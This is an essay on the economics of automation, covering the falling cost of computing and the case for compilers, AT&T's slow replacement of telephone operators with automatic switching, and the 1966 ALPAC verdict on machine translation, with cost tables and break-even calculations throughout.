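Calculating by machine in the 1940s cost about a ninetieth as much as paying someone to do it by hand. But a typical machine cost as much per year as 19 workers, however little the office used it, so not every office should have bought one. Clerks with desk calculators competed better with computers than clerks with pens did, and on these figures an office that needed fewer than about ten of them should have kept them. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, shows that the capital cost per machine rose sharply in the 1940s even as the cost per calculation fell, so anyone following the price of a whole machine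 would have seen an increase.

A 1946 contest in Tokyo shows how a comparison with exceptional workers can mislead. A champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric desk calculator in Japan in four of five rounds. The champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, and the calculator operator took 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation, but a person who had just passed the lowest abacus licensing exam was only about 10 per cent faster than someone with a pen. A manager deciding whether to buy calculators would have employed people much closer in speed to the newly licensed user than to the champion.

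Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the yearly cost of a machine stayed at roughly the wages of 20 to 30 workers, while its speed rose more than a thousandfold. A 1960s computer was therefore hardly a better purchase than a 1940s one for an office with a small, fixed amount of arithmetic, but organisations that could find more calculations to do benefited from the extra speed.

### Machine time and programmers' time

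Nordhaus's costs leave out software, the instructions that somebody had to write for each job. The first programmers wrote in *machine language*, the numerical codes that the hardware carries out directly. An *assembler* is a program that uses computer time to save human time by converting short written commands into these codes. A compiler does the same with something close to ordinary formulas.

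John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped set out the basic design of the modern computer, reportedly thought translating programs was a poor use of computer time. His students at Princeton translated programs into binary by hand until one of them, Donald Gillies, wrote an assembler to do it. Gillies recalled that von Neumann was very angry and said that using a valuable scientific instrument for "clerical work" was a waste. John Backus, who led the development of the programming language Fortran at IBM, remembered a similar reaction in 1954, when von Neumann, then a consultant to the company, asked why anyone would want more than machine language.

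Both stories come from IEEE Computer Society's *John Louis Von Neumann*, and neither is strong evidence. The first paraphrases a former student's memory, and the biography has needed correcting on at least one other point, who supervised Alan Turing's doctorate. The argument is still worth examining because it would have been natural when computers were scarce.

By the table's figures, an hour on a typical 1950s computer cost about as much as 30 hours of a worker's time. An assembler therefore saved money if it did more than 30 hours of hand translation in an hour. A machine that did arithmetic 118,000 times as fast as a person could probably do that easily, even if its speed advantage in translating was much smaller. Von Neumann's objection makes more sense if the computer had a queue of scientific work waiting and the students cost almost nothing. An assembler also had to fit into scarce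 memory, since the median 1950s machine had only about 37,000 bits of fast memory, less than 5 kilobytes.

Compilers were harder to justify, because a compiled program could run more slowly than one a skilled programmer wrote by hand. Suppose a program takes 200 hours to write in machine language and then uses 10 hours of computer time. With a compiler, it takes 50 hours to write but uses 20 hours of computer time, including compiling. If programmers earn the same wage as the workers in the table, the costs are as follows.

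| Method | Hours of programming | Hours on a 1950s computer | Total cost in the 1950s (hours of wages) | Total cost in the 1960s (hours of wages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine language | 200 | 10 | 500 | 211 |
| Compiler | 50 | 20 | 650 | 72 |

In the 1950s the compiler costs more than it saves, because it saves 150 hours of programming but adds computer time worth 300 hours of wages. By the 1960s a typical computer was about 25 times as fast and cost slightly less per hour relative to wages, so the extra computer time is worth only about 11 hours of wages and the compiler saves far more than it costs.

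In this example, the compiler breaks even once the cost of computing halves relative to wages. At the rate Nordhaus finds between the 1950s and the 1960s, that took about 19 months. For a program that ran ten times as long, computing had to become 20 times cheaper relative to wages, which took a little under seven years. A manager in the mid-1950s could therefore have been right to reject a compiler for a particular program but foolish to train new staff only in machine language.

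This reversal happened because computing became so cheap that programmers' time made up most of the remaining cost. A tool that saved programming time but used more computer time was then worth having. The change did not require higher wages for programmers, though they would have made it happen sooner.

### How much calculation would people want?

Each of these comparisons was based on a fixed amount of work. Airy considered the tables an observatory needed, and an office manager the ledgers the clerks already kept. Von Neumann, if the stories are accurate, assumed that programs would remain few enough for students to translate by hand.

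A typical electronic computer of the 1950s could do as much arithmetic as 118,000 people, so nine of them could have replaced about a million people working by hand. If the amount of calculation had stayed the same, a large country would have needed only a few dozen computers, and forecasts of a tiny market would have been correct.

The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which use grows for each 1 per cent fall in price. If it is greater than one, total spending rises as the price falls. Relative to wages, the cost of calculation fell by a factor of about 45 between the 1940s and the 1950s. For spending on calculation to keep pace with wages, people had to find about 45 times as much to calculate.

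Some of the demand for computers came from tasks that no one would have paid clerks to do. Nordhaus lists weather forecasting and nuclear weapons design among the early uses, and medical imaging among the later ones. The cost of doing such tasks by hand is a poor guide to demand, because hardly anyone did them at that cost.

Price was not the only influence, however. Between 1900 and 1920, the total number of calculators ever made rose from about 8,200 to 910,000. Over roughly the same period, the cost per calculation fell by only about a third, by Nordhaus's estimate. Such a small fall is unlikely to have produced a hundredfold increase by itself, so even a forecaster who knew the exact cost of calculators would have missed most of this growth. Businesses also needed faster and more accurate bookkeeping, and the typewriter industry had developed much of the engineering behind the new machines.

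The Scheutz engine shows that making calculation cheaper does not always create demand for it. The engine cost far less than Babbage's, but its buyers had few tables to make and could not easily use it for anything else. Cheaper calculation did create more work when the machines were flexible enough to do it, as with adding machines, which almost any office could use, and electronic computers, which could switch from one kind of problem to another.

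In November 1822 Babbage predicted that demand for calculation would grow until the labour involved held back science, unless a machine relieved it. He admitted that he might have "anticipated too far the period" when such a machine would become necessary. Nordhaus dates the sharp break in the cost of calculation to about 1944, roughly 120 years later.

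## Why did AT&T keep telephone operators for decades after automatic switching was invented?

In the early 1900s, engineers at AT&T found that automatic telephone switches saved little or no money compared with operators. By 1917 they expected savings in large cities, but small towns had less to gain, and the company did not convert its last exchange to automatic switching until 1978. AT&T owned the Bell telephone companies, which served nearly 80 per cent of American telephones by 1932. In the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators.

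### How a call got through

Wires ran from each telephone to a local building called an exchange. When someone lifted the receiver, a lamp lit up on a switchboard there. An operator asked which number the caller wanted and connected the two lines with a cord. Large cities had several exchanges, and a call between two of them usually needed two operators, one to take the request and pass the call on, and one at the other exchange to ring the telephone and complete the connection.

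Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. The first exchange to use his system opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). In later versions the caller turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. In a simple system with three-digit numbers, dialling 3 led the switches to the lines in the 300s, dialling 5 led them to the 350s, and dialling 2 led them to line 352.

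### What AT&T's engineers compared

AT&T tried out automatic equipment in the early 1900s, but manual switching had become fast and reliable by then. According to a 1937 company history quoted in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), the automatic systems allowed no "material savings or better service than manual". From 1907, AT&T's engineers ran laboratory tests, field studies and economic comparisons almost continuously.

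In September 1910 AT&T's chief engineer, John Carty, presented the case against automatic exchanges to European telephone officials in Paris. According to *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I* (Conklin, 2008), Carty argued that the equipment was too expensive to buy and maintain, saved less operator labour than its supporters said, and cost more in total each year. He preferred a *semi-automatic* system, in which the caller still spoke to an operator, who then set the switches. He also predicted that automatic exchanges would suit future needs even less than present ones.

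AT&T abandoned that forecast within seven years. In 1917 it began advising its local companies to adopt mechanical switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers had compared mechanical and manual switching on speed, accuracy, cost, versatility, customers' opinions and the difficulty of finding operators. Mechanical switching now matched operators on speed and errors, and internal estimates suggested that it might save money in large cities. The engineering department expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent. Bell's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, although Price dates its first fully automated office to December 1921.

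Carty's claim about the decision is harder to judge than his forecast. New Zealand's government sent its chief electrician abroad in 1911 to look at the same kinds of equipment, and the resulting report, *Telegraph and Telephone Matters in America and Europe* (Buckley, 1912), recommended automatic exchanges for the country's four main cities. But New Zealand's switchboards were obsolete and wearing out, so they had to be replaced anyway. The head of its Post Office thought it fortunate that the main cities had not yet bought the latest manual system. AT&T had been installing that system for years, so automatic exchanges would have had to be cheap enough to justify scrapping it. Carty and Buckley could both have been right, as often happens when one buyer would have to scrap recent equipment and the other would not.

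### Why independent companies went first

After Bell's main patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started up. By the time of Buckley's report, about 300,000 of America's 8.25 million telephones were automatic, and all of those belonged to independents. Many of these companies were building their first exchanges and had no switchboards to scrap. Each could also try unusual equipment on its own. The Bell companies followed standards set by AT&T, whose engineers had to consider how a change would affect the whole network.

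Automatic exchanges could run unattended, which was an advantage in very small exchanges, where a manual switchboard needed an operator all night even if only two or three people called. The German Post Office found automatic exchanges cheaper below about 200 lines if customers wanted all-night service, and also above about 3,500 lines. In between, manual exchanges were cheaper at the high prices it had paid. Officials in New Zealand expected daytime service in a small town to cost about the same per year with either method, but a night attendant would add £250 to £300 a year to the cost of a manual exchange.

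Price says automatic switching flourished first in small towns and the countryside, and argues that its cost structure favoured small firms because each extra customer made a network more expensive to connect. But the independents also used it in big cities, where they competed directly with Bell and advertised privacy and freedom from operators' mistakes. By 1912, Los Angeles and Chicago each had more automatic telephones than New Zealand had telephones of any kind.

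Rivalry may have influenced AT&T as well. Conklin reports that AT&T installed manual switchboards when it bought independent companies with automatic exchanges, until subscribers and city authorities in places such as Los Angeles objected. Cost is a doubtful explanation, because AT&T already owned the automatic equipment and only its operating cost mattered. For an exchange the size of Wellington's, Buckley put the annual operating cost at £2,430 with automatic equipment and £5,466 with a modern manual switchboard. Older automatic equipment probably cost more to maintain, and AT&T also wanted a uniform network, but on these figures it was giving up a large saving.

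### Everything connected to the switchboard

Feigenbaum and Gross say one reason AT&T took so long is that it had designed almost everything else it did around operators, so it had to make many other changes before automatic switching paid off, as factories did with electric motors.

Before automatic switching could replace operators, callers needed a way to dial telephone numbers themselves. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but nobody could dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name and then the number. Every subscriber also needed a new telephone and directory, and had to learn to dial, which the company taught through demonstrations, radio announcements and cinema previews.

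Operators had also timed calls, written the tickets used for billing, helped callers who were lost and dealt with emergencies. Each exchange that automated had to find another way to do this work, hire mechanics, rewire its lines and sometimes move to a new building. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Large cities converted one exchange at a time over many years, so engineers had to make the old and new equipment work together. According to Time's *Business* in the mid-1920s, a dial user calling someone on a manual exchange first had to dial an operator there.

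Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can make a good machine unprofitable. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and long-distance service. Each activity involves a task of its own and a task shared by all of them, which for AT&T was switching. The firm can do either task by hand or by machine, and the cost of one activity is

g = 1 − (α/2) × m − β × s

Here m is the number of the two tasks the firm has automated (0, 1 or 2), and α/2 is the saving from automating one of them. The term s is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 otherwise, and β is the saving from matching methods. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are manual. Automating only switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 on labour but loses the 0.15 saving from matching methods. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65.

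This firm should not install an automatic switch without also automating its other activities, even if the switch is free. Automating everything would cut its operating costs, but converting every activity may be too expensive until the machines improve or the market grows.

Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model can't be used to estimate how much of the delay these links caused. The archives show that the changes were real, and census records support this. After a city converted, its telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians. Buckley found a similar obstacle in Germany, where the law let subscribers switch between several ways of paying for calls. The Post Office there said it could not introduce automatic exchanges in Berlin until the law changed.

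Customers' habits seem to have been less of a problem than AT&T feared. In Munich, about 60 per cent of subscribers disliked the automatic system when it arrived, but fewer than 2 per cent did about two years later. Independent telephone companies in Dayton and Grand Rapids had been running dial systems successfully since about 1903, so a company with one local network could make the necessary changes fairly quickly. The poor results of AT&T's trials are probably enough to explain why it refused to adopt automatic switching for the first 15 years or so.

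### Cities and small towns

Feigenbaum and Gross's other reason is the size of the network. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten times as many subscribers have about a hundred times as many connections. They assume the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to these connections, so the saving from a machine would grow with the square of the number of subscribers.

Suppose an automatic exchange saves a tenth of a cent a year for each possible connection, but its equipment costs $2 a year more per subscriber than a manual switchboard.

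| Subscribers | Possible connections | Yearly saving in operating cost | Extra yearly capital cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,500 loss |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 gain |

The break-even point is about 4,000 subscribers. If better manufacturing halves the extra capital cost to $1, the break-even point falls to 2,000, but the exchange with 1,000 subscribers still won't break even until the extra cost falls to 50 cents. Large cities therefore automate first and small towns much later, even when one company owns all the exchanges and knows everything about the equipment.

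AT&T generally converted larger cities first. Feigenbaum and Gross collected conversion dates from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98 per cent had at least begun converting by 1940. The figure was 79 per cent for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 per cent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent for the rest. About 43 per cent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so many small exchanges were left to convert. The last one converted was on Santa Catalina Island, California, which had about 2,000 residents in 1978.

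The square rule is probably too strong, because operators are paid to connect the calls people make, and most possible connections never carry a call. Buckley's estimates for two sizes of exchange allow a rough check.

| Yearly cost | 500 lines, manual | 500 lines, automatic | 6,000 lines, manual | 6,000 lines, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and depreciation | £216 | £416 | £3,000 | £4,530 |
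| Operators and supervisors | £490 | £160 | £4,680 | £0 |
| Other staff and maintenance | £180 | £305 | £1,580 | £3,210 |
| Total | £886 | £881 | £9,260 | £7,740 |

The automatic exchange saves £5 a year in total at 500 lines and £1,520 at 6,000, so size matters. But the saving in staff and maintenance rises only from £205 to £3,050, about 15 times as much for 12 times as many lines. Under the square rule, it would be 144 times as much. Buckley also assumed that the larger automatic exchange would depreciate more slowly. At the smaller exchange's rate, the larger one would save £1,010 a year in total.

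National figures also suggest that staffing needs grew more slowly than the square of the number of telephones. Between 1902 and 1917, before Bell had converted any exchanges to automatic switching, the number of American telephones rose almost fivefold and the number of telephone employees a little more than threefold. This is not a direct test, because part of that growth came from new exchanges in new towns.

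Both of Buckley's examples are single exchanges, and manual costs rose faster once a city had several. He estimated that a city with several large exchanges needed 50% more operators to receive calls from other exchanges. Operators there also had more exchange names to learn and more routes to choose from. The advantage of automatic switching therefore grew faster than the number of subscribers, which is enough to explain why cities converted first.

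### Operators, wages and shortages

In company documents, AT&T cited rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators as reasons for automating. It warned in a 1930 memorandum that, at the current rate of growth, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T caused part of this shortage by hiring mainly young, white, American-born women and being strict about their behaviour.

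After accounting for city size, Feigenbaum and Gross find no evidence that cities converted earlier where more young women already had jobs. Such a pattern would be expected if scarce labour drove the conversions. Young women's employment rates were also not changing in the years before a city converted. But the share of employed young women who worked as operators was rising quickly, which suggests that AT&T's own growth was straining the supply.

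Price, by contrast, calls the rise in wages during and after the First World War probably the most important reason for Bell's change of mind. The two findings are compatible, because a nationwide wage rise would have made automatic switching more attractive everywhere, and a comparison between cities would not detect that. Employment rates are also an indirect measure of how hard it was to hire, and the census recorded them only once a decade. Wages may therefore help explain why Bell began converting around 1920, while city size may help explain why New York was converted before Catalina. The postwar part of the wage rise, however, came too late to explain the 1917 recommendation.

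Feigenbaum and Gross describe the number of operators as falling by nearly 50 per cent after conversion to automatic switching in cities of up to 100,000 people, but their estimate of −0.443 in logarithms is a fall of about 36 per cent. Both figures are well below the 70 to 80 per cent that AT&T's engineers had forecast, but the forecast was for large cities, and the census count included operators who handled long-distance calls and enquiries. A companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020), found that operators working when their city converted were more likely ten years later to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work. Later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew.

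According to Price, the number of operators nationally rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century, because people were making so many more calls. This growth made forecasting difficult, and forecasters erred in both directions. In 1940 a witness told Congress that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years, but it took another 38. In 1964, with the number of operators below 250,000, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought that their relative decline might be nearly over. She doubted that any machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls they still dealt with, but twenty years later the number of operators had fallen to 40,000.

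### Was AT&T a special case?

For most of this period AT&T was a monopoly, and regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that these rules encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because spending on equipment helped it justify higher prices. Local newspapers often reported price increases when a town switched to dial telephones. With its profit margin limited, AT&T also had to serve more customers to earn more, and manual switchboards were holding back its growth. Both points answer the objection that a regulated monopoly may have little reason to cut costs, since it cannot keep much of the saving and has few rivals.

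Countries with different rules also converted slowly. Britain took 64 years from opening its first automatic exchange in 1912 to closing its last manual one in 1976. Australia took 79 years, from 1912 to 1991, and Bell took 59, from 1919 to 1978. This is good evidence that American regulation did not cause the delay, but much weaker evidence about the effect of monopoly, because state-run postal services controlled the telephones in both Britain and Australia.

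The independents offer better evidence on competition. Some had automatic exchanges by 1901, 18 years before Norfolk, and several were competing with Bell in the same cities. Competition therefore probably brought the first machines into use sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that more competition would have sped up the rest of the conversion, because rival companies would have split each town's subscribers, leaving each exchange with fewer lines to spread the cost over.

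## Was the 1966 American verdict against machine translation right?

In November 1966 a committee of American scientists reported that machine translation was slower, more expensive and worse than human translation. The committee was right about the main system then in use, which translated Russian documents for the US Air Force. Its case against cheaper, uncorrected machine output was weaker. As a forecast, its verdict held for about ten years for weather bulletins and for several decades for most other text.

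### The committee's question

By April 1964, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding machine translation research for about a decade. That month, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on what to fund. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and the other members were linguists, computer scientists and a psychologist. Two of them had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to the historian John Hutchins in *ALPAC* (1996).

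The committee thought research could deserve support either as science or because it promised to cut costs, improve performance or meet a need soon. It decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it compared machine translation with other ways of getting Russian documents into English. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as producing useful text without human help, which nobody had yet done for general scientific writing.

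The report prints four machine translations of a Russian passage on space biology. Guinea pigs became "maritime piglets" in one version, and cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics" in another. John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, had 18 Harvard students rate sentences from six translations of another Russian text for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study.

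### What the Air Force was paying

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio had been running an IBM translation system since February 1964. It translated about 100,000 Russian words a day. Staff who knew Russian then corrected the translations, a step called *post-editing*.

Government agencies paid from $9 to $66 per 1,000 words for translation. One of the cheapest sources, at $16 per 1,000 English words, was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home. The Air Force counted Russian words instead. Since 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 English ones, the office's price was equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words.

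| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | – |
| Machine with post-editing | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |
| Machine without post-editing | $7.63 | – |

The machine was therefore about 10 per cent cheaper than the Air Force's own translators, but much more expensive than the Service. The committee overstated this second gap when it wrote that the Service could do the work for less than half the price. By the committee's own conversion rate, the Service charged 60 per cent of the machine's $36. But the $36 left out overheads and equipment, so the machine's full cost was higher.

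The computer accounted for about $3 of the $36. Post-editing took 31 per cent, and preparing the final pages, with their figures and equations, took 40 per cent. If typing in the Russian, running the computer and printing the result had been free, the Air Force would have spent about $28.50 on the remaining steps. Some of that had little to do with translation, since page preparation cost about $14 in-house, while the Air Force paid contractors only $5.40 to insert graphics. But even with page preparation at $5.40, post-edited machine translation would have cost about $27.

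The delays also came mainly from people and queues. The computer translated about 7,500 words an hour, so an average document of 8,000 words took roughly an hour of machine time out of those 109 days. An earlier draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, put the average delay at about 180 days.

The Air Force already owned its system, so it was right to compare $36, roughly the system's operating cost, with the Service's full price. Switching to the Service would have saved about $320,000 a year, assuming 220 working days. The Service also had room for the work, because it had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in a typical month.

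The evidence on quality was less decisive. Seven editors ranked ten documents and generally preferred the Service's five to the Air Force's five. But the Air Force document that ranked last was an unedited draft by a human translator, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

### How many readers make a human translation worthwhile?

The Air Force could also have skipped post-editing and given its analysts the raw output. That would have cost $13.97 less per 1,000 words than using the Service, but the analysts would have read more slowly. The committee compared the two effects with a formula:

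S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

S is the saving per 1,000 words from using raw machine output. C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, $21.60 and $7.63. W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, which the committee put at $10, and N is the number of readers. T_M and T_H are the hours a reader needs for 1,000 words of the machine and human versions. The committee assumed from Carroll's experiment that raw output takes twice as long to read, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08.

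Each reader therefore loses 0.08 hours, worth 80 cents. Dividing $13.97 by 80 cents gives a break-even point of about 17.5 readers, which Hutchins rounds up to 20. With 18 or more readers, it was cheaper to pay once for a human translation than to have everyone spend extra time reading the machine's.

| Change to the committee's figures | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Raw machine output costs nothing | 27 |
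| Human translation costs half as much | 4 |
| Readers' time costs twice as much | 9 |
| Raw output takes 21 per cent longer to read, not 100 per cent | 83 |

Making the machine free raises the break-even point by only about ten readers, while making its output easier to read raises it almost fivefold. The 21 per cent figure, which the committee did not use in the formula, comes from another experiment in the same report that tested people on scientific documents translated by the Air Force's system. Those readers also understood 25 to 29 per cent less than readers of human translations, so some may have kept up their speed by missing things.

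The number of readers was even less certain. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, and the committee treated this as 175 readers. Yet it complained elsewhere in the report that the government was translating material nobody would read. If only ten of the 175 read a document through, raw output saved about $6 per 1,000 words. The formula also leaves out the value of speed and of using a rough version to decide whether a document is worth translating properly.

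Some scientists did find unedited machine translation useful. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began using a system from Georgetown University in 1964 and kept it after the report came out. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977), written by the system's operators, reports that they translated only on request, billed the users and normally left the text unedited. More than 90 per cent of the users who answered a survey rated the service good or acceptable for their own subject. They had chosen to use it, so the committee could still have been right about most readers. François Kertesz, who promoted the service at Oak Ridge, said that it cost no less than human translation but was much quicker.

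### Fast translators and slow translators

The committee also tested post-editing by sending 23 translators one passage to translate from Russian and a machine translation of another passage to correct. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, so the machine translation saved no time on average.

Individual translators differed widely from the average. The four fastest translated 16.3 words a minute but post-edited only 10.4. The four slowest translated 5.3 words a minute and post-edited 8.5, a gain of 60 per cent. The machine might therefore have helped an employer with slow translators, though it would have been useless to one with fast translators. The sample was small, and most of the translators were new to post-editing, but the ten with experience were no quicker at it than the rest.

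Of the 20 translators who said whether they would post-edit regularly for a lower rate than they earned from translating, 11 said yes, and most of those would have accepted half their translation rate or less. Hardly any of them post-edited fast enough to keep up their hourly earnings. A client could therefore have paid less per word for post-editing even though it took as long as translating, and the translators would have borne the loss.

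### Hutchins's criticisms and the committee's defence

Hutchins agrees that machine translation was poor and did not justify the money spent on it. His main criticism is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and officials, chiefly for English translations of Russian documents, and overlooked the needs of commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. The scientists and officials needed unusually little translation, because most scientific papers were already in English. The committee found plenty of translators looking for work, and saw no reason to mechanise a small and already depressed industry.

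Hutchins also thinks some of the report's evidence was unfair. The report compared four systems' translations of an unprepared scientific article with the much more readable results of a 1954 demonstration. That demonstration had used a few sentences chosen to suit the machine, and two of the four later systems were still experimental. The report's figure of $20 million for ten years of government research was probably too high. Hutchins puts spending on machine translation in the United States nearer $12–13 million, because the larger sum included computer equipment, conferences and $59,000 for the committee. The difference matters little because the money had already been spent.

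In the 1995 essay *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, Hutchins puts some of the blame on the researchers. Most had aimed at fully automatic translation as good as a person's, which was the goal the committee judged them by, and few had asked how imperfect output could be used economically.

The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres. It also recommended machine aids for translators. In a German trial, a computer printed a glossary of each document's technical terms in order of appearance. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average and made more mistakes. Only four translators took part, but machine aids were a sensible direction, and Hutchins says professional translators eventually adopted them.

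The committee said there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden success was possible but very unlikely. It also printed a letter from the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was sure that fully automatic translation would work one day but said that nobody could guess when. He added that "if it is possible, then it will be economical in the future", because computers were improving so quickly. The optimists' forecasts were less accurate. Early in 1967 the director of the Georgetown project predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years.

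Many people took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, and for a long time researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in the subject. He adds that the report's direct effect is easy to exaggerate. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975.

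### Weather forecasts and aircraft manuals

Canada had a far greater need for translation than the committee found in Washington, because its government had to serve the public in both English and French. Its Translation Bureau handled 73 million words in 1968–69 and 276 million in 1981–82. The Bureau paid a group at the University of Montreal to build two systems, with very different results.

The first, Météo, translated weather forecasts from English into French and went into daily use in May 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence. Météo left any sentence it could not fully analyse to a translator, and nobody had to post-edit the rest. In *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), one of its developers reports that Météo received 11,000 of the 18,000 words the weather section translated each day and completed about 80 per cent of them, or roughly half of the section's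 work. Computing cost 3 or 4 Canadian cents a word, on a machine that would otherwise have been idle. The service spread across the country without extra staff. Before Météo, few translators had lasted more than six months in the repetitive work, but by the early 1980s almost all of them had stayed for at least two or three years.

The second system, TAUM-AVIATION, was meant to translate the maintenance manuals of a new patrol aircraft. Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, describes a test on 14,000 words in March 1980. The system's translations scored about 80 per cent as high as human ones, but it produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Including revision, machine translation cost 18.3 cents a word and human translation cost 14.5 cents.

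The evaluator expected that gap to narrow in regular use and was more worried about the dictionary. Each new term cost about $49 to add, and one person could add at most 450 a year. The system also needed a team of eight, so it had to translate five or six million words a year to cover their cost. The Bureau did not have enough similar manuals to reach that volume, and it dropped the project in September 1981, after spending more than $2.7 million on machine translation in five years.

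The Bureau also tried three commercial systems. All of them cost less per word than human translation, but the revisers found the output so tiresome to correct that they often started again from the original. In a separate trial of one of these systems, people using only a word processor were nearly twice as fast as the system's best users, counting every step. Fifteen years after ALPAC's report, its objection to post-editing still held for technical manuals, even in an organisation with an enormous amount to translate.

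### Who wanted raw output?

The Air Force kept its machine and later replaced it with Systran, a system descended from the Georgetown work. By the mid-1970s, the Air Force was sending out nearly half of its 15 million translated words without post-editing. By 1986, a program could flag likely errors in Russian-to-English output, and a skilled editor who checked only those could get through 15 to 20 pages an hour. ALPAC's translators managed about two pages an hour, though they corrected everything.

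In *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* (Pedtke, 1997), an official at the same Air Force centre reports that the centre was still translating by machine on a large scale. It had recently put Systran on a secure network open to more than 100,000 intelligence staff, who were requesting several thousand translations a month. Pedtke was promoting the technology and gives no cost comparison. But many of these requests were probably for documents nobody would have paid a translator to translate, just as computers took on calculations nobody would have paid clerks to do.

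### From statistics to language models

Météo and Systran relied on dictionaries and rules that people had written. In the late 1980s IBM revived an older idea, *statistical translation*, in which a program learns from large collections of existing translations how words and phrases usually correspond. This method avoided much of the work that had made TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary so expensive, but it needed the collections in electronic form and enough computing power to process them.

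By then, post-editing had begun to save some companies money. One Canadian firm reported saving $300,000 in 1990 by sending its documents to a bureau that used machine translation. In the mid-1990s Hutchins still expected all commercial output to need revision before publication. The introduction to the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Humans and Computer-assisted Translation* (2014) says that quality had improved tremendously over about ten years. Post-editing had become a cost-effective alternative to translating from scratch, although most raw output was still not good enough to publish. By about 2014, ALPAC's cost comparison was therefore no longer a safe guide to general text.

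Neural translation replaced most statistical systems soon afterwards. It uses a network trained on whole sentences, so it handles word order and context much better, which were major problems for the systems of the 1960s. Large language models can also follow written instructions about style and terminology, so a company can supply its style guide and approved translations, whereas the Montreal group had to program each term by hand.

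By 2026 researchers were testing language models for post-editing, the correction of machine translations, which had taken up almost a third of the Air Force's costs. They compared the results with human translations of more than 550,000 words and with output from Google Translate and DeepL. They also tried using the language model to translate directly from the original, because this was faster and avoided paying for a first machine translation. The cost of a finished text still depends on whether somebody has to check it, but a person no longer has to repair nearly every sentence.

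### What would an investor have lost?

An investor who accepted the verdict in 1966 and put $1 million into another investment earning 8 per cent a year would have had about $2.3 million by 1977, when Météo started, $6.3 million by 1990 and $40 million by 2014. A stake in general-purpose machine translation would have had to grow more than that to be the better choice. That seems unlikely for most of the period, especially since the methods that eventually worked used little from the hand-written grammars an investor could have paid for in 1966.

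Someone willing to back a narrower product would have missed more by accepting the verdict. Météo took two years from contract to daily use, and ALPAC's figures didn't rule out such a system, because the committee had examined only general scientific text. Systran also found government customers who would accept rough translations. These opportunities appeared within about ten years of the verdict, but they were small; Météo translated little more than three million words a year.

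The loss to the United States as a whole is harder to estimate. According to Pedtke, the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation research between 1978 and 1993, compared with about $70 million in Europe and $200 million in Japan. Hutchins believes that ALPAC's focus on English damaged American work on other languages. But an American company revived statistical translation, so spending more did not necessarily bring a lasting lead.

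For decades, the verdict was a good guide for someone choosing a career. A person who became a translator at 22 in 1966 would have been 70 by 2014.

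## What did standard investment appraisal leave out of factory automation?

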